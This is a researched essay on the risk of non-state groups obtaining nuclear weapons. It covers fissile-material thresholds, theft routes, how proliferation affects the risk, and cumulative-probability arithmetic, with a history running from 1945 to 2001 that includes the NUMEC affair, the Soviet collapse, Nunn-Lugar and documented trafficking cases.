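# The risk of nuclear weapons reaching non-state groups, how proliferation affects it, and what this implies for AI

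## What a non-state group would need, and what proliferation means

The gravest form of nuclear terrorism is the explosion of a nuclear weapon by a non-state group, meaning an organisation that is not a government. This has never happened, and there is no credible evidence that any such group has held a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. Since 1945, officials and scientists have worried that governments might lose control of a bomb. Many of them have added that proliferation makes this more likely, because every new warhead, storage site or nuclear-armed state is one more chance for something to go wrong. In the 2020s, writers on AI began to apply the same reasoning to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

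Whether the reasoning is sound depends on what a group would have to obtain and what counts as proliferation. People who use the reasoning often leave both vague.

### The material

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in a usable form. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope (a variety of the same element with a different atomic mass) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent U-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually has 90 percent or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, classes uranium as highly enriched (HEU) from 20 percent upwards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials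 Basics*, enrichment is the main barrier to making uranium fit for weapons, and independent analysis suggests that some uranium below the 20 percent threshold could also be used in them.

Reactors produce plutonium in their uranium fuel. The used fuel also contains waste so radioactive that the fuel is very hard to steal. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically, which removes that protection. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) traces reprocessing to the American wartime programme, which used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, and attributes later civilian interest to an unfounded worry that the world's reactors would run short of cheap uranium. Such civilian uses have left weapons-usable material in countries that never built a weapon.

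Enrichment and reprocessing require industry on a scale that only states have managed. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, told Canadian parliamentarians that making highly enriched uranium or plutonium is probably well beyond any plausible terrorist group (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). He said that more than 90 percent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went into the material, and the rest into designing and building the weapon. That figure describes a state starting from nothing, and it doesn't show that designing and building a weapon is easy. Bunn thinks this would take a well-organised group with real technical skill and a good deal of time, but he notes that government studies in several countries have found a crude weapon plausible. Sceptics consider this step a much greater obstacle. Both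 sides agree that the material is the bottleneck, and that a group unable to make it must get it, or a finished weapon, from somebody who already has it.

Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, a Wilson Center monograph, concludes that a non-state group can get a bomb only through a state's deliberate act or its negligence. Former US senator Sam Nunn argues in *The Greatest Danger* that al Qaeda wants nuclear weapons, that the material for them is in many poorly secured places, that a group that got the material could build a weapon, and that a group that built one would use it. Nunn introduces the first two claims with "we know" and the last two with "we believe", which suggests that the evidence for the last two is weaker.

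The usual measure for quantities of nuclear material is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 8 kilograms for uranium-233 (a much rarer isotope that reactors can produce from thorium) and, for HEU, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The HEU figure counts only the isotope, so it corresponds to about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment or 125 kilograms at 20 percent.

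These values include an allowance for losses in processing, and their purpose is to settle how often inspectors must visit. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that they are therefore not the least a bomb requires, though people often read them that way. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, comes close to this reading when it states that "just 25 kilograms" of HEU would give terrorists a weapon as devastating as those of 1945. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. The significant quantity is also designed for safeguards, which check that states do not divert material to weapons,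 rather than for nuclear security, which protects material against thieves and saboteurs. It therefore gives only a rough idea of what a small group would need.

Two other threats are often called nuclear terrorism. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive. It causes no nuclear explosion, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) lists significant economic damage and public fear among its likely effects. Litwak thinks such an attack is much likelier than a nuclear explosion, and much less destructive. The other threat is sabotage of a nuclear plant that releases radioactivity. Bunn considers sabotage perhaps as likely as an accident to cause the next major release. Neither threat requires HEU or separated plutonium. Hospitals and businesses everywhere use radioactive sources, and a power plant is a possible target whether or not its country has nuclear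 weapons. The argument about proliferation therefore has little bearing on either threat.

### The routes

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) distinguishes four ways a group could get a weapon or the material for one, because each calls for a different policy.

- **Deliberate transfer by a state.** A government gives or sells the weapon or material to the group.
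- **Theft by outsiders.** People without authorised access take it from a site or from a transport, by force, stealth or deception.
- **Theft by insiders.** Somebody with authorised access steals it, or helps others to do so.
- **Purchase of stolen goods.** The group buys on a black market what somebody else has already stolen.

Outsider and insider theft overlap more than the list suggests. Bunn notes that in the documented cases where outsiders stole nuclear material, they had help from inside, and he counts such thefts as insider thefts. Any material a group buys must first have been stolen, possibly years earlier and by a thief with no particular buyer in mind. Better guarding today cuts off future supply but does nothing about material that has already been stolen.

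Most specialists regard deliberate transfer as the least likely of the four routes. The Tobin Project's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* gives the standard reason: if investigators traced a terrorist bomb to its source, the retaliation would threaten the survival of the regime that supplied it. This threat deters only a government that expects investigators to succeed, so Litwak wants the United States to advertise its ability to identify the origin of nuclear material. He makes an exception for North Korea, the one state he thinks might sell. Although deliberate transfer is unlikely, in Litwak's account the fear that Saddam Hussein might acquire a nuclear weapon and pass it on drove the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

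### Three claims in one word

"Proliferation raises the risk" can mean that more warheads raise it, that more sites raise it, or that more nuclear-armed states do. These counts have not moved together since the Cold War. In a speech for the fiftieth anniversary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Nunn said total stockpiles had fallen 75 percent from their Cold War peak. The number of countries with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, a rough proxy for the spread of sites, had dropped from a peak of 57 to 26 when Litwak wrote. But the number of nuclear-armed states rose to nine with North Korea's first test in 2006. The world should therefore be far safer than it was in the 1980s if the number of warheads drives the risk, but more dangerous if the number of states does.

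The claim that more warheads mean more risk is the easiest of these to state and, taken alone, probably the weakest. A group needs only one weapon, or roughly one significant quantity of weapons-usable material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the world stock of such material at nearly 2,000 tonnes, so scarcity is not what stops a group. If an army doubles the number of warheads in a bunker, its walls and guards stay the same. Extra warheads matter mainly when they lead to more storage sites, more transports or more people with access, and the claim is then about sites.

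A new site adds guards who can fail and employees who can steal, while a new warhead in an existing bunker does not. The crudest version of the claim that more sites mean more risk gives each site the same fixed chance of a theft, so that doubling the number of sites doubles the risk. Bunn attributes that assumption to a 1997 model, and a similar assumption about the quantity of material to a 1984 model. He objects that thieves choose targets where they think they can succeed, so the worst-guarded sites account for most of the danger. A new, strongly guarded site may add almost no risk, while a single neglected one adds a great deal. His own model starts from the number of groups and the attempts they make. Even so, new sites raise the risk to the extent that some of them are easier targets than existing ones.

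The claim about states is the broadest, because a state that acquires weapons also acquires sites. It also sets its own security rules. When Bunn described the field in 2006, there were no binding global rules, and standards varied widely between countries. A state's political order may also break down, and Bunn argues in *Beyond Crises* that chaos or insurgency in a nuclear-armed state is extraordinarily dangerous. Finally, a new nuclear state adds a government that could in principle hand over a weapon, which more warheads or sites in existing states would not do. The danger also depends on which states have weapons, so a count of states misses much of it. Litwak named Pakistan, Russia and North Korea as the likeliest sources of a terrorist bomb, for quite different reasons. He included Russia, a long-established nuclear state, because of its vast inherited stocks and because it had ended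 its nuclear-security cooperation with the United States.

### How risk accumulates over time

Warnings about nuclear terrorism often take the form of a probability over a decade or a lifetime. Such figures rest on a simple piece of arithmetic. Let p be the annual probability, the chance that the event happens in a given year. The chance that the year passes without it is then 1 − p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that n years in a row pass without the event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one event is what remains:

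1 − (1 − p)^n

At 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one event in 50 years is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent. The engineer Martin Hellman has applied the same reasoning to nuclear war between states, and found that at 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience one in a lifetime of about 85 years. He adds that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still be useful, because the plausible range is so wide.

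By the same formula, the chance of 50 years without an event is 0.5 percent if the annual probability p is 10 percent, and 60.5 percent if p is 1 percent. Fifty years without an event is therefore strong evidence against an annual probability of 10 percent but hardly any evidence against 1 percent. It also matters which event p refers to. An acquisition attempt, meaning one serious effort by a group to obtain a weapon or material, is far likelier than a successful acquisition, which is in turn likelier than an explosion. An estimate for one of these is a poor guide to the others without estimates for the steps in between.

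If p is constant, the cumulative probability of an attack rises every year even though the world has become no more dangerous. The claim about proliferation is that p itself rises as warheads, sites or states multiply, and calculating that an attack is more likely than not within some period doesn't show this. The table compares constant probabilities with two that change halfway through.

| Annual probability | Total after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
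|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent throughout | 65.1% | 92.8% | 99.5% |
| 1 percent throughout | 9.6% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 percent for 25 years, then 2 percent | 9.6% | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| 1 percent for 25 years, then 0.5 percent | 9.6% | 22.2% | 31.4% |

In the bottom row, the annual danger halves but the total still climbs from 22.2 to 31.4 percent, so the total can grow even while the world gets safer. A falling p would not by itself refute the proliferation claim either. The claim is that new nuclear states make p higher than it would be without them, and p could still fall if better guards or fewer willing groups lowered it by more than the new states raised it.

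People who make this argument often add that an attack is inevitable given enough time, which is true if p never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if p started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total probability of an attack would never exceed about 18 percent.

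## 1945 to 1990: the first warnings and the first rules against theft

The first people to worry about a hidden nuclear bomb had an enemy government in mind. According to the Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was asked at a closed Senate hearing in 1946 whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of an atomic bomb into New York and blow up the city. He said they could. When asked what instrument would find such a bomb, he said a screwdriver, to open every crate. He had given much the same answer in December 1945 to Senator Eugene Millikin, who hoped that something like a mine detector might work.

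The senators were thinking of agents of a rival power, although "three or four men" now sounds like a terrorist cell. Secret government work also focused on rival powers for years. *Nuclear Terrorism: How Big a Threat?* (Richelson 2012) describes Project Screwdriver (1950 to 1952) and its successor Doorstop (1953 to 1970), which aimed to catch Soviet-bloc diplomats bringing nuclear material into the United States. *Intelligence Estimates of Nuclear Terrorism* (Zenko 2006) reviews five decades of declassified estimates and finds that clandestine attack was a regular concern throughout, with the Soviet Union, China and al Qaeda among the suspected attackers.

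A state that smuggled its own bomb into America would not need to steal one, so the number of American plants holding uranium and the quality of their fences did not affect that threat. The number of plants began to matter only when officials started to worry about theft.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme and regulated the civil nuclear industry, leased HEU to private companies. It charged them for any they lost, and relied largely on that charge to make them careful. In early 1965 a routine inventory revealed a shortage at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC).

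Published figures for the shortage vary because they measure different things. Mattson gives the main ones in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. AEC auditors found that 178 kilograms of U-235 in HEU had gone missing since the plant opened. They could attribute a little under half to known processing losses, which left 93.8 kilograms unexplained. This is the "200 pounds" of most press accounts and nearly four times the IAEA's significant quantity. The total kept growing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, later expected 337 kilograms to remain unaccounted for once the plant had closed.

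NUMEC paid for the missing material but maintained that further processing losses explained it. That explanation is more plausible given how much material the plant handled. In 1967 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the plant's cumulative losses at about 260 kilograms, or 1.2 percent of the U-235 it had received. One significant quantity was about a tenth of a percent of the plant's receipts, so a thief could have hidden that much in ordinary waste. AEC staff had admitted to their commissioners in February 1966 that the accounting system presumed honesty and financial responsibility and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion. They advised the commissioners to tell Congress that the AEC had no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out.

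Suspicion centred on Israel, because NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had many dealings with Israeli officials. In February 1976, Carl Duckett, a deputy director of the CIA, told a small group at the NRC that his agency believed the uranium had ended up in Israel. Victor Gilinsky and Mattson, one of whom attended the briefing, recalled it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2014.

The most telling evidence would be the traces of HEU that the CIA reportedly found near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Some accounts say their composition pointed to an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Only Portsmouth made uranium enriched to 97.7 percent, all of it for naval reactors, and NUMEC processed that fuel. But the only document in Mattson's collection that supports this link is a diary entry by the former AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, and the CIA has released none of its operational records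 on the case. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Duckett himself saw no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium, but Mattson disputes this. A former NUMEC employee also told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen armed strangers loading canisters onto a truck one night 15 years earlier.

Mattson believes a diversion took place, though he calls the evidence strong but "not incontrovertible". The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) describes a secret 1978 GAO review that failed to resolve the question. The Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, suggests that digging up an old waste dump nearby may be the only way to settle the matter.

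Theft is therefore a serious but unproven explanation for the confirmed shortage. If the uranium was stolen, it went to a government, not a non-state group. The NUMEC case matters here because the AEC could not tell whether a theft had occurred. If insiders did take several bombs' worth of uranium, nobody noticed until a stocktaking, and investigators could not establish what had happened even after decades.

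### Private thieves and the plutonium economy

Concern about private thieves grew gradually. In January 1969 the AEC proposed heavier criminal penalties for unauthorised diversion of nuclear material, according to a hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A few years later GAO auditors visited plants that held such material and found broken locks and holes in the fence at one of them. The AEC agreed that protection there was inadequate. By then Palestinian gunmen had attacked Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and Richelson dates American concern about a terrorist nuclear device to that year or earlier.

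*Nuclear theft* (Willrich and Taylor, 1974), a report to the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, is the best-known statement of the argument. Mason Willrich was a law professor, and Theodore Taylor had designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. They expected nuclear power to expand and the industry to start using plutonium as fuel, so that weapons-usable material would pass through many commercial plants and travel between them. They thought enough information was already public for a small group to make a crude bomb. In their view, protecting the material was therefore the main remaining barrier, and a good system could keep the risk of theft very low. Taylor was gloomier elsewhere. He said at one point that it was already too late to prevent a few bombs and at another that it would be too late in ten or fifteen years, but fifteen years later no group had made one.

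Also in 1974, consultants led by David Rosenbaum told the AEC that its safeguards were inadequate against terrorist groups. Because the AEC had commissioned the study, it was hard to dismiss as the work of opponents of nuclear power. Senator Abraham Ribicoff made the Rosenbaum report public and was later one of three senators who asked Congress's technical advisers for a full assessment.

The most quoted finding of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) is that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device" if it had the nuclear material and a fraction of a million dollars. The analysts added that the group could not accurately predict the yield, that the device might fail completely, and that a careless member might die making it. Still, they saw a "clear possibility" that a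 clever and competent group would succeed.

Willrich and Taylor both sat on the study's advisory panel, and Taylor also belonged to its five-member task force on nuclear weapons, so the study was not wholly independent confirmation of their view. But J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos chaired the task force, and other members came from the Sandia and Livermore weapons laboratories, so people with long experience of real weapons also supported the judgement. The judgement covered only the last step. On acquisition, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that turning material from the ordinary fuel cycle of existing power reactors into a bomb would be "verging on impossible" for such a group, unless somebody first reprocessed the spent fuel commercially.

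The danger therefore depended on how large the plutonium industry became. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of the same assessment, cites projections made between 1974 and 1976 that by 2020 the United States would have about 60 plants handling plutonium, 2,000 reactors and more than a million plutonium workers. Forecasters had already cut these numbers sharply by 1977. That April President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and the large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened. Other countries, notably Britain and France, did reprocess on a large scale. But the United States never built the industry that had alarmed people in the early 1970s, so the American safety record does not show that they were wrong.

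The Office of Technology Assessment also expected the theft of finished weapons to become more likely if both proliferation continued and security in the new nuclear states was lax. It wrote this a few years before the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that new nuclear states could make war rarer. The office added that a country's own security cannot keep it safe while another country guards the same kind of material poorly, because thieves can travel to the weakest target.

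Security at American plants was uneven. In 1976 regulators reviewed whether 15 licensed facilities with significant amounts of HEU or plutonium could each withstand one dishonest employee, or three well-armed outsiders who might have one insider's help. Eight could. The NRC then began to require protection against two or more insiders working with a larger and more heavily armed group.

### Jenkins's objection

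Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, thought the alarm rested on a mistaken idea of what terrorists want. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) argued that terrorists generally use violence deliberately, to gain an audience, and that mass casualties could turn the population against them. He therefore considered a nuclear explosion one of the least likely threats and expected hoaxes and minor incidents instead. He did accept a mild form of the proliferation claim, that serious incidents might slowly become more likely as nuclear facilities multiplied and technical knowledge spread.

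The evidence of the time favoured him. *The Non-State Adversary* found that no single terrorist incident in the previous 50 years had killed more than 150 people, although groups could have killed many more with conventional explosives. It also listed 288 threats or violent incidents against American nuclear sites and related offices between 1969 and 1975, including 240 bomb threats and 14 bombings or attempted bombings. There were a further 38 nuclear hoaxes. The paper identified no group anywhere that had tried to acquire material for a nuclear explosive.

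They also gave reasons for the restraint. Mass murder might alienate sympathisers and provoke a crackdown that the public would support. Planning it might also split the organisation, and a member who objected could betray the plot. But they did not think these reasons would restrain every group. A desperate group might strike one catastrophic blow, and a nihilistic one might want destruction for its own sake. A group could also set off a bomb at an important but nearly empty site to create a spectacle without killing large numbers of people.

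Jenkins applied similar reasoning to organised crime. He described it as a conservative business with steady profits from gambling, prostitution and narcotics, which nuclear blackmail would put at risk. In a 1975 study, the MITRE Corporation disagreed. It thought criminals would steal nuclear material for another party if paid enough. Some who shared Jenkins's doubts could still imagine criminals brokering stolen material.

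Later attacks disproved the statistical part of Jenkins's case. A truck bomb at a barracks in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, and a bomb on Air India Flight 182 killed 329 people in 1985. On 11 September 2001, al Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people. After these attacks, nobody can argue that terrorists in general avoid mass killing, or infer from this that no group would want a nuclear weapon. The reasons for restraint may still hold for most groups, which would make the willing ones rare. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins still considered the threat overblown and argued that measures to keep weapons from states and to secure existing stocks would largely deal with it. John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued in the same paper that the threat was growing.

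Jenkins may have been right about intentions in the decades before 1990. Bunn thinks there is a reasonably strong case that, until the late 1980s, no group was both willing to use a nuclear weapon and capable enough to have some chance of getting one. If so, the absence of nuclear terrorism up to then is poor evidence about either security or proliferation. When no such groups exist, even a badly guarded site adds nothing to the immediate risk of a terrorist bomb, which the models of 1984 and 1997 did not account for.

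### Locks, guidance and a treaty

Governments responded to the danger in several ways, and left most of the decisions to each country. The earliest measure was the permissive action link, a lock inside a warhead that is meant to prevent it from detonating unless somebody enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American warheads in Europe, many of which were at bases shared with allied forces. The main fear was that allied troops or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission, but the lock also makes a stolen warhead far less useful.

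Bunn mentions a 1977 terrorist attack on an American nuclear weapons base in Germany, but he knows of no confirmed attack by outside terrorists that was clearly meant to steal a weapon or nuclear material. Kennedy's order applied only to the United States, and the US Navy did not fit coded locks to its submarine missiles at any point in the Cold War. No treaty required other nuclear states to fit them, and in 1986 a private panel, the International Task Force on Prevention of Nuclear Terrorism, was still urging all of these states to do so. Coded locks also do not protect HEU or plutonium in a factory.

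The IAEA issued recommendations for physically protecting nuclear material in 1972 and published a revised version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. The guidance sorts material into three categories by type and quantity, and recommends stricter protection for the more dangerous ones, including guards, barriers and limits on who may enter. Governments could dilute or ignore this advice because, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1977, the IAEA had no power to enforce physical security. Exporting countries could insist on a minimum level of protection before they sold nuclear technology or fuel, but this gave them no influence over a country that produced its own.

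The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987, turned part of this advice into law. It required its members to protect civilian nuclear material during international transport, with stricter protection for higher categories of material. The top category begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of U-235 in HEU, respectively a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities. A low threshold makes sense because thieves might combine several small hauls. Members also had to make theft of civilian material a serious crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and cooperate in recovering stolen material.

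The convention left each government to decide how to protect material in domestic use, storage and transport, and it did not cover military material. Its protection rules would therefore not have applied to the plant at Apollo, a domestic factory that made fuel for the navy.

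## 1991 to 2001: the Soviet collapse and the argument from numbers

On 15 December 1991, days before the Soviet Union dissolved, the moderator of the television programme *Meet the Press* asked the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Cheney said that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 of them, which he called "a ballpark figure", and did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent, as many as 250 could still be outside their control. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) quotes his answer most fully.

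This is the simplest form of the argument from numbers, which multiplies the number of weapons by a loss rate, so the estimated losses grow in proportion to the arsenal. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but both inputs were guesses. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who worked on the problem as an assistant secretary of defence under President Clinton, puts the total at 35,000 weapons on thousands of sites in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2012). That would raise Cheney's estimate from 250 lost weapons to 350. The loss rate had even less support, because Cheney cited no record of Soviet losses and used 99 percent only to illustrate excellent work. He also applied the same rate to every weapon, whether it was on a missile in a silo or in a depot in the Caucasus.

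The calculation also doesn't show whether weapons would be lost one at a time or all at once. If each of 25,000 weapons has a separate 1 percent chance of being lost, the average loss is 250, and the number will be between about 220 and 280 in 19 cases out of 20. If instead there is a 1 percent chance that central control collapses and every weapon is lost, the average is still 250, but 99 times in 100 no weapons are lost. Better guards would help in the first case, but in the second almost everything depends on whether the state collapses.

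### Where the weapons went

People worried most about tactical weapons, which armies meant to use on the battlefield. These were smaller than the strategic warheads aimed at American cities and missile sites, and Allison writes that some would have fitted into a duffel bag. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many there were. The best estimates are at least 22,000, which people often take for the number stranded outside Russia. In 2012 Allison wrote that the 22,000 were spread across all fifteen Soviet republics, including Russia, and that 14,000 had come back from the other republics. In 2018 he wrote that the same 22,000 were in 14 of the 15 new states. The 2012 account is more detailed and makes better sense, and it implies that about 8,000 were in Russia all along. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported only that several thousand warheads of all kinds were in republics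 that had asserted their independence.

The Soviet Union had already begun to pull back its tactical nuclear weapons when President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its own. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise in October, and Boris Yeltsin renewed it in January 1992. Over roughly the next year, the Russian military moved the remaining tactical weapons from the other republics to central stores in Russia by truck, train and aircraft. The promises were voluntary, and either side could reverse them. In a review of the initiatives, Susan Koch concludes that it is still uncertain how fully the Soviet and Russian governments kept their promises.

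The strategic warheads outside Russia were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, most of them on intercontinental missiles. Allison counts 3,200, while a September 1991 CIA list that Blanton and Savranskaya published has 3,429. The main fear was that three new nuclear-armed states would appear, not that warheads would be stolen. Ukraine alone would have had the third-largest arsenal in the world. Moscow kept the launch codes, but many of the engineers who had developed the control systems were Ukrainian. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel and for American and Russian assurances of its independence and territorial integrity. The last warhead left Kazakhstan in April 1995, and by the end of 1996 all the strategic warheads were in Russia.

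Nobody has found a single Soviet nuclear weapon outside Russian control since then, at least as far as the public knows.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Allison recalls that when the moderator asked what the United States could do, Cheney could suggest only preparing for the worst. But Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had already amended a defence spending bill to let the Pentagon use $400 million of its own budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Bush had signed the legislation three days before the interview.

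The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, commonly known as Nunn-Lugar, paid for the removal of the strategic warheads from the three republics. By 2012 it had also paid for the destruction of more than 2,370 strategic missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Some expenses were small, such as the $5,000 the Americans spent on lunch, dinner and mementos when a Ukrainian missile division dismantled a missile and eliminated its silo in October 1996. The budget later grew to about $1 billion a year, and Allison puts total American spending over twenty years at $20 billion. His total includes a scheme under which the United States bought uranium from Russian warheads, diluted for use as reactor fuel. He expected the scheme to consume the equivalent of 20,000 warheads by 2013.

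Blanton and Savranskaya give the Nunn-Lugar programme much of the credit for the fact that no warheads leaked, but its timing limits how much it can explain. The tactical weapons, which were the easiest for a thief to carry off, were back in Russia by about the start of 1993. Allison himself says that legal restrictions and bureaucratic obstacles held back the programme's work against theft until 1994. Most of the credit for the tactical weapons therefore belongs to the Russian soldiers and officials who guarded and moved them, whose professionalism Allison also praises. The programme has a much stronger claim to credit for the removal of the strategic warheads, because American money was one of the main inducements for Ukraine to give them up.

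Returning the weapons to Russia reduced the number of countries and sites that held them, but it also concentrated them in a country in disorder. At the end of the Clinton administration, an official task force under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler still saw an unacceptable risk of failure in American programmes with Russia, and estimated that completing them would cost $30 billion. Much of this cooperation continued until relations broke down over Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014.

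### Lebed's missing weapons

The best-known challenge to the clean record came from Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1996. In 1997 he told visiting American congressmen, and then the television programme *60 Minutes*, that Russia could not account for many of its suitcase-sized nuclear weapons. His figures varied between accounts. On television he said more than 100 of about 250 were missing.

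The Russian government denied that any weapon was missing, and some officials denied that such weapons had ever existed. But Alexei Yablokov, a former environmental adviser to Yeltsin, told a committee of the US Congress that he had met people who had worked on them, and that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had ordered the weapons. American officials said they had no evidence that any were missing.

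Lebed based his claim on an inquiry he had started in office, which was unfinished when Yeltsin dismissed him. Weapons it had not located may have been in another depot or dismantled, with the paperwork missing. Lebed was also a political rival of Yeltsin and had an interest in portraying the government as negligent. Yablokov's evidence supports the claim that the weapons existed but not that any were lost, and none has surfaced since.

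Any Soviet weapons that did go missing are probably less dangerous now. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian specialist, wrote in 1994 that Russian warheads had a permitted life of 12 years. Russia had an interest in stressing such limits while negotiating with Ukraine, but nuclear weapons do need regular maintenance. Even a weapon that no longer works would contain weapons-usable material.

### Thefts of uranium and plutonium

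Thieves did steal nuclear material. A Russian military investigator examining a 1993 theft of uranium from the navy concluded that potatoes would have been harder to steal. According to an American embassy cable of November 1994, the Soviet system had relied on secret police and on the isolation of its nuclear workers, and individual sites lacked the protection that was normal in the United States. This system collapsed with the Soviet state, and wages soon went unpaid. In July 1993 the atomic energy minister told Yeltsin that Russia's two nuclear weapons design centres had not paid that month's salaries.

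*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) reviews 18 cases from 1992 to 2001 that involved the former Soviet republics. It includes only cases that several independent sources corroborated or that governments officially reported to the IAEA, and it warns that even these may not have happened as reported. The table lists the main cases. Some details about the people involved come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*.

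| Place and date of discovery | Material | Thief or holder | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, October 1992 | 1.5 kg of 90% HEU | Employee of the institute | Police caught him during an unrelated investigation |
| Vilnius, May 1993 | About 150 g of 50% HEU | Unknown | It lay in a bank vault, inside a shipment of beryllium |
| Andreyeva Guba, July 1993 | 1.8 kg of 36% HEU | Two naval servicemen | Security forces discovered the missing fuel rods |
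| Tengen, May 1994 | 6 g of plutonium | German suspect in another matter | Police came across it in his flat |
| Sevmorput, June 1994 | 4.5 kg of 20% HEU | Naval officer | A man whom the thief's brother asked to find a buyer told the authorities |
| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g of plutonium | A Colombian and two Spaniards, with Russian accomplices | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg of 87.7% HEU | A Russian, a Czech physicist and a Belarusian | An anonymous caller told police which car it was in |
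| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg of 21% HEU | Worker at a fuel plant, with two others | Russian agents ran a sting |
| Batumi, April 2000 | 920 g of 30% HEU | Four suspects | Georgian police arrested them |

The Podolsk thief was Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer who took the uranium out in small amounts over five months. He was typical of the early thieves, most of whom were employees who acted alone, needed money and had no idea how to sell what they had taken. Most of the buyers they found were undercover police or intelligence agents. Bunn writes that terrorists do not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts. But he also mentions a 2003 Russian criminal trial, which revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client.

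The amounts were small compared with what a weapon needs. The HEU on Potter and Sokova's list contains about 11 kg of U-235, less than half the IAEA's significant quantity, and the plutonium comes to less than a twentieth of one. The HEU total leaves out one case on the list, a reported plot in 1998 to steal 18.5 kg of HEU from a plant in Chelyabinsk province, which the security service said it had stopped before any material left. Nobody ever had all of the listed material in one place, though the Prague seizure alone contained nearly a tenth of a significant quantity of U-235.

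Some of these cases may not be real. Russia told the IAEA that its agents had seized 3.05 kg of 90 percent HEU in St Petersburg in 1994, but no other source corroborates this, and Potter and Sokova found no report of a prosecution. Some Russian analysts suspect that officials invented or altered the case to have something to report. Others think the local security service made up the Chelyabinsk plot to impress Moscow. Totals therefore differ widely. Potter and Sokova derive 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered material from the IAEA's list for 1993 to 2001, while a database at Stanford University listed over 40 kg.

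Some losses have never been explained. In 1997 Russian inspectors reached a physics institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia that fighting had cut off for years. They found the building abandoned and up to 2 kg of 90 percent HEU gone. A senior official of the institute later said that only 655 grams had gone missing and that they had turned up in Poland, but he then accepted that the total might have been 2 kg or more. Georgia never reported the loss to the IAEA. In 2001 a Russian regulator told an IAEA meeting about a loss of nuclear material that his agency placed in its most serious category. The receiving plant had recorded a different amount from the one on the shipping document, and he could not say whether the cause was theft or a bookkeeping error.

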